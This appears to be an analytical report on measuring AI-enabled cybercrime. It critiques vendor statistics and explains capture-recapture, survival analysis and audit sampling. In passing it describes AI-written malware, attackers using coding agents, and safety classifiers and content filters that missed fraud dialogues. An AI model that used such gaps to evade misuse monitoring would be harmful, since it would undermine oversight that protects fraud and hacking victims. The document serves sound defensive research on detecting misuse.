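CrowdStrike measures breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and the first move onto another machine. Among criminals, the average was 98 minutes in 2021, 62 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. The decline started before capable AI was widely available, but the last drop, 40% in one year, was the steepest, which is what we would expect if AI had begun to speed up intrusions.

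Faster defence could also lower the average breakout time, because only intruders who break out have a breakout time. Suppose one intruder needs 20 minutes to break out and another needs 100. If defenders take two hours to react, both intruders break out and the average is 60 minutes. If defenders take one hour, they stop the slower intruder and the average falls to 20 minutes, although neither intruder has become faster.

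### How soon attackers use a flaw

Google's researchers estimate that the average time from the release of a fix to the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and −7 days in 2025. A negative average means that, on average, attacks came before the fix. Kutscher concludes that attacks now "routinely" come before the fix, but that doesn't follow from a mean. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the fix and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean is −7 days, even though nine of the ten fixes came before the attack. A median, or the share of flaws exploited before the fix, would be more informative.

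These figures cover only flaws that attackers are known to have used, and the recorded date of the first attack depends on how thoroughly people search old records. Better searches find earlier attacks, which makes attackers look faster.

More recent data also point to rapid exploitation. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) reported on flaws with a published proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates how to exploit the flaw. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation it observed took place within 48 hours of the code's publication. The short observation window may explain part of this. If code was published on 28 June, the data would include an attack the next day but not one in August. Analysts also tend to watch a flaw most closely when it is new.

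Verizon reports that 991 of the 1,526 flaws in CISA's catalogue in February 2026 showed signs of exploitation during the previous year, and nearly half of those were under attack almost every day. Only 20% of the flaws attacked almost daily had been registered in 2024 or 2025. Working attack code for the older ones has presumably circulated for years, so AI's ability to write such code quickly would add little. AI could still help criminals choose victims or run more attacks at once.

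The catalogue is a poor measure of trends. Each entry, which Verizon calls "a timestamp and not a timeline," records the day CISA listed the flaw, but not how many attackers use it or when they stop.

### Labels for AI-made malware and messages

Analysts try to infer AI use from what attackers leave behind, because cyber telemetry doesn't record it directly. The inference is most reliable for malware that contacts a model while it runs. For example, LAMEHUG, which a Russian state-linked group used against Ukrainian government bodies in 2025, contains prompts that ask a language model for commands to collect documents, and anyone who examines the program can read those prompts.

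Malware that a model only helped to write is harder to recognise. CrowdStrike links two ransomware programs, FunkLocker and RALord, to WormGPT, a model without safeguards, because they share encryption flaws that occur in its templates. This is good evidence, although someone could have copied the flawed code from another criminal. In other cases CrowdStrike says only that a group "likely" used AI. Methods that rely on characteristic mistakes will mostly catch careless criminals, because a competent programmer who corrects a model's output may leave nothing to find. Text offers even weaker signs, such as the em dashes that Verizon jokes have replaced typos as the way to spot a phishing email.

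For large numbers of emails, researchers can use a classifier, a program that sorts messages into AI-written and human-written. Its mistakes matter less than one might think, provided their frequency is known. Two numbers describe them. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written emails that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of human-written emails that it leaves alone. The flagged emails are a mixture of correct hits and false alarms:

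flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests under the name of the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 10% of phishing emails as AI-written, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share of AI-written emails is then 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%. Out of 10,000 emails, about 667 are AI-written, and the classifier flags 533 of them. It also flags 467 of the 9,333 human-written ones, so nearly half of its flags are false.

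When AI-written emails are a small minority, the estimated share depends heavily on the classifier's specificity. If specificity were 0.99 instead of 0.95 and 10% of emails were still flagged, the true share would be 11.4%. If it were 0.90, false alarms would account for all the flagged emails and the true share would be zero. A classifier whose specificity is uncertain by a few percentage points can't distinguish between these cases.

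Researchers can estimate specificity on phishing emails from before November 2022, when hardly any criminals used language models. They can estimate sensitivity by having models write phishing emails and measuring the share the classifier flags. Both estimates go out of date as criminals switch to newer models or edit the text, and as people who write their own emails use grammar and translation software that makes their text more like a model's. If the specificity in the example fell from 0.95 to 0.92, the flagged share would rise from 10% to 12.8% with no change in who wrote the emails. An analyst who kept using the old specificity would report that the AI-written share had grown from 6.7% to 10.4%.

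Researchers usually get the emails in the sample from another classifier, a filter that judged them malicious. Suppose that AI writes 30% of all phishing emails, and the filter catches 60% of those but 90% of the rest. Only 22% of the caught emails are then AI-written. The correction would recover the 22%, not the 30%, because it uses no data on the emails that got past the filter. Either figure would measure how often AI is used to write phishing emails, not the uplift it gives attackers.

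### An 89% rise in attacks

CrowdStrike's most striking figure is an 89% increase in 2025 in attacks by what it calls AI-enabled adversaries. This covers attacks by groups that use AI, which may include attacks in which they didn't use it. If a group used a chatbot only to translate its emails, its attacks without emails would presumably count too. CrowdStrike (2026) headlined a press release "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%", which readers will take to mean attacks carried out with AI.

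The passage of the report that gives the figure doesn't include the number of attacks or define an AI-enabled group. What the figure means depends on whether it covers the same groups in both years. Suppose that 100 groups each carry out ten attacks a year, and that CrowdStrike knows of 37 that use AI in 2024 and 70 in 2025. Attacks by groups known to use AI rise from 370 to 700, an increase of 89%, while the total stays at 1,000. The number of groups known to use AI could rise because more groups took it up or because analysts got better at noticing it.

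If CrowdStrike instead took the groups known to use AI in 2025 and looked up how many attacks they had made the year before, the increase would be real for those groups, but they might not be typical. A group that attacks more often gives investigators more chances to find traces of AI, so groups that happened to have a busy year are more likely to be in the sample.

Even with a fixed and typical set of groups, the 89% increase would show an uplift ratio, U, of 1.89 only if CrowdStrike was equally likely to detect an attack in both years and the groups would have attacked no more often in 2025 than in 2024 without AI. The first condition is doubtful because CrowdStrike extended its threat-hunting service to data from other firms' security products. The second is doubtful because hacking also grew for other reasons. CrowdStrike reports increases of 38% in intrusions linked to China and 130%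 in incidents linked to North Korea, though some of those groups use AI themselves. If similar groups without AI had increased their attacks by a hypothetical 40%, U would be 1.89/1.40, or 1.35.

In its detailed assessment, which is more cautious than its headline, CrowdStrike finds that AI mainly improves established techniques and that LAMEHUG was not meaningfully more effective than ordinary malware. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". That is a demanding standard, because AI could make many break-ins somewhat faster or cheaper without directly causing any of them.

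### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used for many websites, released fixes for two serious flaws that had already leaked. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, can let an attacker run commands on a server without a password. Many organisations were watching for attacks, so this is a rare chance to compare their records of the same event.

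Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) reports that by the next day the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, while officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of none that had succeeded. Counts of attackers differed between observers. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists nine internet addresses used in attempts to exploit the flaws on its small set of decoys in the first 48 hours. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) gives 1,187 addresses over five days, from 1,730 sensors on the systems of 771 organisations. Request counts are an even worse guide to the number of campaigns, since OffSeq's decoys received 269 requests from a single address.

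OffSeq's decoys only imitate a server, so no attack on them can succeed. Researchers need decoys with the actual flaw to observe successful attacks. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity deployed such decoys and recorded 35 cases in which attackers gained the ability to run commands. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* notes that he deliberately chose a configuration that made this easy. As of 26 October, there were no reports of mass exploitation. This is consistent with Karimi's results, which showed that the attack could work but did not measure how often it worked on ordinary servers.

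GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), which also draws on decoys, recorded 209,276 attempts by 28 October, of which two succeeded, both from the same address. The ratio of successes to attempts depends on how many of the decoys were vulnerable and how often attackers repeated requests that had no chance of working, so these figures don't show that about one attack in 100,000 succeeds.

Some early reports of success turned out to be wrong or unproven. The security company Sophos withdrew one. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, said on 23 October that an attack on a European government agency had involved the flaws, then retracted the statement on 25 October. A count made on the 24th could therefore have included a success that the company later could not confirm.

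Meanwhile, real break-ins had gone unreported. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign that compromised 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. The security company Dream attributes the campaign to a Chinese group. The news came out on 29 October, so most of the 24 break-ins had already happened by the 26th, when no successful attack on a real victim was publicly known.

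The sources even disagree about how quickly attackers used the flaws. Greig (2026) reports in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* that Amazon traced attempts back to 17 October. The time from the fix's release to exploitation is −4 days if measured by Amazon's first attempt, about two days by Dream's firewall data, five days by the date CISA added the flaws to its catalogue (26 October), and seven days by the first successful exploitation GreyNoise recorded.

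Decoys would probably have missed the firewall campaign. The attackers began with about 19,000 firewalls visible on the internet and narrowed them by country and software version to a list of 240 targets. A decoy that imitates an ordinary web server would not have been on that list. If AI makes it easier to choose targets this carefully, decoys will record a shrinking share of the activity.

Dream also found that the attackers had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. It knew this from traces it had recovered of the attackers' own tools. The firewalls' logs alone would not have shown the use of AI, because the requests and commands in them look the same whether a person or a model wrote them.

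## Estimating the campaigns that no one recorded

During the PHP attacks, every observer recorded some attackers and missed others. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between incomplete records like these to estimate how many cases are on no list at all. When two organisations search separately, the less their lists overlap, the more campaigns both have probably missed. Ecologists developed the method to count animals, and health researchers use it to count people who are hard to survey, such as drug users.

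### From overlap to total

An ecologist who wants to know how many fish live in a lake can catch some, mark them and put them back, then return for a second catch. If 30% of the second catch carry a mark, the first catch was probably about 30% of all the fish. Cheng, Eck and Crawford (2019), in *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set*, review this method along with several related ones. For misuse, let n₁ be the number of campaigns on one list, n₂ the number on another, m the number on both, and N the true total. If the second list is a fair sample of all campaigns, the first list's share of the second should be about the same as its share of the total:

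m / n₂ = n₁ / N, and therefore N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In an invented example, an AI developer lists 120 campaigns in a year, a security firm lists 80, and 24 are on both lists. The developer has found 30% of the firm's campaigns (24 of 80), so its 120 should be about 30% of the total, N, which is then 400. The two lists together contain 176 different campaigns: 96 that only the developer found, 56 that only the firm found, and the 24 they share. That leaves an estimated 224 on neither list. The estimated detection probability, p, is 0.3 for the developer and 0.2 for the firm.

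Chance alone can change this estimate a lot. If there really are 400 campaigns and the lists are independent, the overlap will be between 17 and 31 about 95% of the time, which gives estimates from 565 down to 310. The relative error can be larger with shorter lists. If the lists have 12 and 8 campaigns and the true total is 40, the overlap could easily be one, two or four, which would give estimates of 96, 48 or 24. Statisticians often use Chapman's correction, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which reduces the bias in small samples and still gives an estimate when the lists have no campaigns in common. In the main example it gives 391.

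Capture-recapture is useful for measuring uplift because it can correct for campaigns getting faster. In an earlier example, AI replaced 100 ten-day campaigns with 300 one-day campaigns, and the number that investigators recorded fell from 63 to 29. Now suppose that two organisations search independently, each with the same daily detection rate of 0.1. Before AI, their lists share about 40 campaigns and the estimate is 100. Afterwards, they share only 2.7 on average and the estimate is 300, which matches the true number even though each list has shrunk by more than half. But such a small overlap makes the estimate imprecise. It would be about 400 if the lists happened to share two campaigns and about 200 if they shared four.

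### Testing the assumptions on misuse

The formula requires a closed population, exact matching of cases, independent lists, and some chance that each campaign is listed. Misuse data meet none of these conditions well.

A population is closed if both organisations are looking for the same set of campaigns. Suppose that the developer's list covers the first half of a year and the firm's list covers the second. In each half, 400 campaigns are live, but only 200 are live in both. The developer still lists 120 and the firm 80, but the expected overlap falls to 12. The estimate is then 800, although only 600 different campaigns took place all year. Using lists that cover the same months avoids most of this error. Bans can still cause some of it, because the firm may never notice a campaign that the developer shuts down early.

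Matching is difficult because campaigns have no shared identifier. A developer knows a campaign by its accounts and prompts, while a security firm knows it by its malware, servers and victims, so both may describe the same campaign without realising it. Missing six of the 24 matches would raise the estimate from 400 to 533, while wrongly matching six extra pairs would lower it to 320. *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* found that the choice of matching criteria affected its results much more than differences in which deaths each source tended to record. Phishing analysts match reports by convention. For example, the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Terminology* treats several reports as one attack if they involve the same hostname and target and arrive within seven days of each other. A different window could change both the number of attacks and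 the overlap between lists.

Independence means that being on one list does not change a campaign's chance of being on the other. Shared intelligence violates this. Anthropic found one Russian influence operation through a tip from an outside project, so the operation would count as an overlap between their two lists even though only the project found it unaided. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) call such cases "precaptured" in *Recapture or Precapture?* and compare them to fish that a researcher keeps from the first catch and adds to the second.

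Suppose that 12 of the 24 shared campaigns are on the firm's list only because the developer passed them on. The firm then found 68 campaigns on its own, 12 of which the developer also found, and the estimate rises from 400 to 680. Jones and colleagues advise researchers to record who referred each case and when it appeared in each source, so that they can remove likely referrals. Developers and security firms could do this with little extra work.

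In the extreme case, one list is copied entirely from another, so m equals n₂ and the formula gives N = n₁, as if the longer list were complete. Comparing the MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker with the AI Incident Database would give this result, because the tracker takes all its cases from that database.

Lists can also depend on each other when organisations share no information, because some campaigns are easier for everyone to find. In the earlier mix of 100 one-day and 100 twenty-day campaigns, two organisations that each have a daily detection rate of 0.1 would each list about 96 campaigns, mostly long ones, and 76 would be on both lists. The estimated total, calculated from unrounded figures, is 122, but the true total is 200. The two lists together already contain 116 campaigns, so the estimate accounts for only about five of the 84 that neither organisation listed.

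Estimating the number of short and long campaigns separately would solve this problem in theory, but the two organisations would both record about one of the one-day campaigns on average. There is a 40% chance that they would have none in common, in which case the formula would divide by zero.

### Bounds instead of a single number

When independence is doubtful, analysts can assume a range of dependence instead. They measure dependence with an odds ratio, OR. Of the developer's 120 campaigns, 24 are on the firm's list and 96 are not, so the odds that the firm also has one of them are 24/96, or 0.25. For campaigns that the developer missed, the odds are 56 divided by the unknown number on neither list. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second. It is 1 if the lists are independent, and 2 if a campaign's odds of being on the firm's list are twice as high when the developer has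 found it too. Rearranging gives the number on neither list, as Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, show:

missing = OR × (only on first list) × (only on second list) / (on both lists)

| Assumed odds ratio | On neither list | Total | Share of campaigns recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 112 | 288 | 61% |
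| 1 | 224 | 400 | 44% |
| 2 | 448 | 624 | 28% |
| 5 | 1,120 | 1,296 | 14% |

If analysts can justify an odds ratio between 1 and 2, the total lies between 400 and 624 campaigns, before allowing for chance. The two lists give no reason to favour either end of this range. Tips raise the odds ratio and bans lower it, so for misuse it may be wiser to allow values below 1 as well. A range from 0.5 to 2 gives a total between 288 and 624. If analysts can't rule out any odds ratio, they know only that there were at least 176 campaigns.

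Two lists alone are not enough to estimate how dependent they are on each other, because they supply only three numbers, here 96, 56 and 24. Every odds ratio is compatible with all three, and changing it changes only the implied number of campaigns on neither list, which nobody has observed. Longer lists would reduce random error but would not solve this problem.

A third list includes some of the campaigns that the first two missed. Suppose that a bank lists 92 campaigns, of which four are also on both the developer's and the firm's lists, 16 are on the developer's but not the firm's, eight are on the firm's but not the developer's, and 64 are on neither. These counts give an odds ratio between the developer's and the firm's lists of (4 × 64)/(16 × 8), or 2. Of the campaigns that the bank missed, 20 are on both lists, 80 are only on the developer's, 48 are only on the firm's, and an unknown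 number are on neither. If the odds ratio is 2 for these campaigns as well, the unknown number is 2 × 80 × 48/20 = 384. Adding the 240 campaigns on at least one of the three lists gives a total of 624.

This calculation still assumes that the developer's and the firm's lists depend on each other as strongly among the campaigns that the bank missed as among those it recorded. If the odds ratio among the missed campaigns were 4, the total would be 1,008. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, explain that every such estimate needs an untestable assumption, however many lists there are, because models that fit the lists identically can give arbitrarily different totals. They advise publishing no estimate if no assumption suits the data. Bounds are a reasonable alternative when analysts can defend a range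 but not a single value, and *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) extends them to larger numbers of lists.

A study of drug use in England by Jones and colleagues shows how much the assumption can matter. They used lists from drug treatment, arrests and probation, which together covered 192,551 problem drug users. Four models reproduced the lists perfectly, but their estimates of the true number ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model rests on the same assumption as the bank example and leads to the highest estimate, which is more than three times an earlier published figure and which experts consider infeasible.

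Sun and colleagues estimated the number of people who inject drugs in Brussels from a field survey, treatment centre registers and a crisis shelter's register. These three lists contained 306 different people. The survey and the shelter register alone gave an estimated total of 272, fewer than the researchers had already counted, probably because the same people tended to be on both lists. Standard models of all three lists gave estimates between 370 and 880. When the researchers assumed only that the odds ratio for each pair of lists was between 1 and 3, the 95% confidence interval was 429 to 561. Allowing odds ratios up to 10 changed it to 436 to 1,310. The upper limit therefore depended heavily on how strongly the researchers allowed the lists to be related.

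### Choosing records that fail for different reasons

Adding another list helps most if it has different blind spots. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this on a computer system where the true number of actions by software agents was known. The same outages interrupted two telemetry logs. With these logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimates were on average 54 actions too low, in runs of 316 to 353 actions. When Theodoro added a record, unaffected by the outages, of the state in which the agents had left the system, the interval contained the true count in 269 runs. Part of the gain came from a more generous way of calculating the interval, but a simpler calculation with the added record still gave an interval containing the true count in 250 runs.

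The experiment used a single test system, and Theodoro excluded 23 of the 300 planned runs for technical reasons, so the experiment's success rate can't be applied to misuse. The lesson about shared failures probably still applies. Two AI developers with similar classifiers are likely to miss similar campaigns, so a record of victims' complaints to banks may add more than a list from a third developer.

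Two sources can share a blind spot, as happened with payments to DeadBolt, a ransomware program that locks data on storage devices. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero, 2023) collected 4,997 DeadBolt payment addresses from two services that scan the internet. Only 34 of the addresses had received money from victims. DeadBolt's operators released each victim's decryption key on the public Bitcoin ledger, which let the researchers find possibly all of the payments. The two services had captured 2.6% of them, and counting the payments found on the ledger raised the estimated revenue from $63,000 to $2.47 million. The services missed payments partly because some infections came before the scanning began. Neither service could have seen those infections, so comparing the two would not have revealed them.

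### An estimate for phishing

In *Fishing for phishes* (2007), Weaver and Collins applied capture-recapture to two phishing reports covering 80 days. They grouped phishing attempts that behaved similarly in several respects into "scams", rather than counting web addresses, and separately counted netblocks, which are blocks of 256 neighbouring internet addresses. They estimated that the two reports together missed about 60% of the scams and 20% of the netblocks involved in phishing.

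A netblock that hosts several scams has several chances to be reported, which helps explain the difference between 40% and 80%. If each netblock hosted three scams, and each scam independently had a 40% chance of being reported, the chance that at least one was reported would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A list can therefore include most of the infrastructure criminals use while missing most of the scams they run on it. The scam is the better unit for measuring uplift because it is closer to a campaign.

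Both estimates depend on how independent the two reports were. Clayton and Moore (2008), in *Co-operating to tackle “phishing”?*, found that competing take-down companies each gathered addresses from many places and that their lists had components in common. If the reports that Weaver and Collins used also had common sources, they overlapped more than independent reports would have, and the true coverage was below 40%.

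### Following campaigns from when they come into view

Capture-recapture estimates how many campaigns there were, but not how long they lasted. Survival analysis with delayed entry can estimate durations even if many campaigns come to light late. Medical researchers use it for patients who join a study some time after falling ill. The method includes each case only from the moment when researchers could have seen it end.

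Suppose that investigators follow 20 campaigns from the first day, and ten of them end within ten days. The investigators then find another 30 campaigns that are already ten days old. They are now watching 40 campaigns, and ten of these end during the next ten days. By a simple count, 40 of the 50 campaigns (80%) lasted more than ten days and 30 (60%) lasted more than twenty.

This count is misleading because the 30 late arrivals had to survive their first ten days to be observed at all. Adjusting for delayed entry leaves them out of the first period, which 10 of the other 20 campaigns survive, or 50%. They count in the second period, which 30 of the 40 campaigns survive, or 75%. The share that lasts more than twenty days is therefore 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%, instead of 60%. A campaign that a ban cuts short counts until the ban, like any right-censored case.

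To use this method, investigators need to know how old each campaign was when they first saw it, and records often lack this information. *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites*, for example, measures a site's lifetime from the earliest time the researchers knew it was online, so any earlier hours are missing. A domain's registration date can substitute for the launch date only if criminals used the domain at once. The method also fails if campaigns are easier to notice when they are about to end. If fraudsters attract attention by sending a last burst of messages before they disappear, investigators will mostly see campaigns with little time left and underestimate how long campaigns last.

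No adjustment can recover information about a stage of a campaign's life that nobody observed. Moore and Clayton found a median lifetime of zero for phishing sites that the responsible take-down company knew about, because more than half of the sites were gone before the researchers could check them. Even with an adjustment for delayed entry, they could have described only the sites that survived until the first check.

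A survival estimate can also help to count missing campaigns. In the invented example, half of all campaigns end within ten days. If investigators see every campaign that reaches ten days, the 30 they found late should be the survivors of about 60. Adding the 20 followed from the start gives a total of about 80 campaigns, of which investigators saw 50.

### Counting each case as 1/p

Estimating 60 campaigns from 30 survivors is a simple case of weighting. A recorded campaign with detection probability p counts as 1/p campaigns, so one with a probability of 0.5 counts as two. The estimated total is the sum of these weights. Cheng and colleagues describe this as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which is unbiased if the probabilities are known and none is zero.

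In the mix of 100 one-day and 100 twenty-day campaigns, the probability p of being recorded is 0.095 for a short campaign and 0.86 for a long one. Each recorded short campaign therefore counts as about 10.5 campaigns, and each recorded long one as about 1.16. A single organisation would record 9.5 short campaigns and 86.5 long ones on average, and weighting these gives the correct total of 200. Capture-recapture gave 122 for the same campaigns, even with two lists. Weighting is more accurate here only because the example supplies the true value of p.

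In practice, analysts would have to estimate p, and when p is small, a small error can change the total a lot. Suppose a record contains 90 long campaigns with a p of 0.9 and ten short ones with a p of 0.02. The estimate is then 100 long campaigns and 500 short ones, or 600 in total. If p for the short campaigns is really 0.01, the total is 1,100, and if it is 0.04, the total is 350. Lowering p for the long campaigns by two percentage points, to 0.88, raises their estimated number only from 100 to 102.

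The estimate also varies by chance. If there are really 500 short campaigns with a p of 0.02, the record will usually contain between 4 and 16 of them, and the estimate for this group will be between 200 and 800, because each recorded case adds 50 campaigns. Collecting data for longer reduces this variation but does not correct a wrong p. Using a single best guess for p can also bias the result. If p is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.03, the average p is 0.02, which gives a weight of 50, but the average of the two possible weights (100 and 33) is about 67.

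Sometimes a single list is enough to estimate p, if it records how many times people reported each campaign. Suppose that 60 campaigns have one report and 20 have two. If reports arrive independently and at the same average rate for every campaign, the ratio of campaigns with two reports to campaigns with one is half the average number of reports per campaign. That average is therefore 2 × 20/60, or 0.67, and p is 1 − exp(−0.67), or 0.49. Under the same assumptions, about 90 campaigns have no reports. But reports of misuse are rarely independent. A warning on social media can prompt many people to report the same campaign, which makes the estimate of p too high and the estimate of unreported campaigns too low.

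The estimate can still be correct when one organisation can never see some of the campaigns. Suppose there are another 200 campaigns, on top of the original 400, whose operators run open-weight models on their own machines. The developer can't see these, but the security firm has a 20% chance of finding each campaign, whichever model it uses. The firm now lists 120 campaigns, the overlap is still 24, and the estimate is 120 × 120/24, or 600. This is correct because the firm's list is a fair sample of all the campaigns, which makes up for the gap in the developer's list.

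None of these methods can detect campaigns that neither organisation had any chance of finding. Even if 1,000 such campaigns existed, the lists would still contain 120 and 80 campaigns with an overlap of 24, and the estimate would still be 400, with the same margin of error. Survival analysis and weighting would not help, because both rely on recorded cases and a campaign with a p of zero is never recorded. To learn about such campaigns, researchers would have to search where nobody has looked, preferably with a design that sets the chance of detection in advance.

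## Sampling designs with a known chance of detection

Capture-recapture and weighting correct a biased record after it is collected, and both depend on assumptions about the detection probability, p. Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by fixing a rule for what to observe before they know what is there. Suppose investigators examine 10,000 of a developer's million accounts, chosen by lottery. If they find seven fraudsters, each one represents 100, so the estimate is 700, with a 95% interval of about 280 to 1,440 from chance alone. As long as the investigators recognise fraud when they see it, the estimate isn't biased towards fraudsters who were busy, unlucky or newsworthy.

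### Random audits of AI usage

A developer could randomly sample the conversations it stores. The main obstacle is privacy, since few users would want strangers to read their chats. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool Anthropic built that partly addresses this. A language model summarises each conversation without private details, the software groups similar summaries, and the model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 in 2024, so large samples are affordable.

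Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) explains that the company already uses Clio to investigate misuse. Unlike a selection of cases, a random audit would provide a rate of misuse, even if it found no cases.

Suppose reviewers check 300,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no misuse. If a share q of all conversations involved misuse, the chance of drawing none would be (1 − q)^300,000, or about exp(−300,000 × q). This chance falls to about 5% when 300,000 × q is 3, which makes q 1 in 100,000. At any higher rate, a sample with no misuse would occur less than 5% of the time, so 1 in 100,000 is the 95% upper limit. The general form, called the rule of three, puts this limit at about 3/n after n random checks without a finding.

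A low rate can still mean a lot of misuse. If a service handles 100 million conversations a month (an invented figure), the limit allows up to 1,000 harmful ones. These could come from 1,000 campaigns of one conversation each or ten campaigns of 100 each. The audit would have a 26% chance of drawing at least one conversation from a given 100-conversation campaign, but only a 0.3% chance of detecting a given single-conversation campaign. Auditors who want to count actors should therefore sample accounts instead of conversations, or trace each campaign they find and weight it by the inverse of its chance of selection.

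Clio's privacy protections can also produce a false zero, because Clio discards groups of conversations below a minimum size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how attackers could extract private information from Clio's summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of that minimum. If misuse made up 1 in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 300,000 would contain about 30 cases. Even if Clio put all 30 in one group, it would discard them, and the audit would report an upper limit ten times lower than the true rate. Anthropic turns off the size threshold when it uses Clio for safety work, and lets a few authorised employees trace results to accounts. An audit for misuse would also need the threshold turned off, and could protect users by publishing only the counts.

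Some misuse can't be recognised from any single conversation. Clio found a network of accounts generating keywords for search-engine spam, although none of the individual conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent and is of little use for finding a single extreme case. It also can't cover customers with zero data retention. An audit therefore estimates how common recognisable misuse is among the users it covers, and running one requires the developer's access.

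Auditors can find more cases for the same effort by checking suspicious conversations at a higher rate. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of 10 million conversations. Reviewers check a random 1,000 of the flagged conversations and find 300 cases of misuse. They also check a random 100,000 of the unflagged ones and find two. Because the chance of selection is known for each group, they can scale up these counts to estimate 3,000 flagged cases and about 200 unflagged ones, or 3,200 in total. The estimate of 200 is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 24 to 720, but without the unflagged sample the reviewers could not estimate how many cases the classifier missed.

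That check matters because classifiers can miss many concerning conversations. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a separate model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was in a random sample. The classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a group about writing extreme sexual and violent fiction, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play. These percentages aren't exact detection rates, because some conversations in each group may have been acceptable and the model's ratings could be wrong.

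### Planted test cases

The limit of 1 in 100,000 assumes that reviewers miss nothing. With the developer's permission, testers can measure how much reviewers miss by mixing invented cases of misuse into the real conversations and counting how many the reviewers catch. The reviewers aren't told which cases are invented.

If the reviewers catch 30 of 50, p is about 0.60 for these cases, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.72. Their audit of 300,000 conversations is then equivalent to a perfect audit of 180,000, and the upper limit rises to 3/180,000, or 1 in 60,000. If p were 0.46, the limit would be about 1 in 46,000.

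Planted cases can also test a developer's whole detection system, from the first alarm to the ban. The testers would have to open accounts and behave like criminals for days or weeks, because some systems react to patterns across many conversations. They would also have to stop before anyone outside the test could be harmed, so they couldn't measure detection that depends on victims' complaints.

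Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, ran a simpler test outside any live service. They studied romance-baiting, in which fraudsters befriend people by text message over weeks or months, then steer them towards fake cryptocurrency investments. They ran dialogues from such scams through three widely used content filters: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API. The filters caught none of them, probably because friendly, supportive messages look harmless. By the same rule of three, a filter that misses all of 100 dialogues could still have a true detection rate of up to 3%. A developer that also checks account behaviour might do better than a filter that checks only text.

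The result of a planted test depends heavily on which cases testers plant. Suppose half of real misuse is blatant, with a 90% chance of detection, and half is subtle, with a 20% chance, so the true average is 55%. If testers plant 40 blatant cases and 10 subtle ones, they can expect the system to catch 38 of the 50, or 76%, and they will set the audit's upper limit too low. Testers are more likely to overestimate detection than underestimate it, because blatant cases are easier to invent.

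Copying real campaigns that the developer has banned doesn't solve the problem, since the developer was able to detect those. Cases that came to light in other ways, for example through a victim, a police seizure or a leak, make a fairer test. The developer could check whether its system had flagged the accounts before anyone reported them. These cases aren't a random sample of misuse either, but the system under test didn't select them. Criminals also adapt, so a p measured last year may be too high today.

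Tests with artificial data may not measure what an auditor needs to know. Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations to the correct broad topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that it can describe ordinary use, but a tool could sort nearly all conversations correctly and still miss most of the few that involve fraud.

### Asking victims

Surveys can reach victims whose cases are in no police file or company log. The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks a sample of people aged 16 and over about crimes they experienced in the previous 12 months, whether or not they reported them. The Office for National Statistics publishes the results in *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), together with the offences that victims reported directly to Report Fraud, the police's national reporting service. The latest figures are for the year to June 2026:

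| Crime | Survey estimate | Change on previous year | Reported directly to Report Fraud | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 4.5 million | +11% | 348,944 | +15% |
| Computer misuse (hacking and viruses) | 817,000 | +23% | 62,241 | +9% |

The reports amount to about 8% of the survey estimate for both crimes. This is only a rough guide to how many victims come forward, because the survey leaves out businesses and covers a somewhat different period, with some crimes going back to July 2024. Part of the yearly rise in reports comes from improvements to the reporting system, which the police replaced in December 2025. The banking association UK Finance also passes on reports from its members, and these rose by 79%, to about a million, mainly because more members took part. The survey doesn't show a similar surge in fraud.

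The household survey's main gap is that it leaves out organisations, which are the victims in most of the hacking cases that AI developers publish. A separate survey found that 19% of British businesses and 14% of charities had experienced at least one cybercrime in the past year. The household survey also leaves out people in care homes, student halls and prisons, and it misses crimes that victims never notice.

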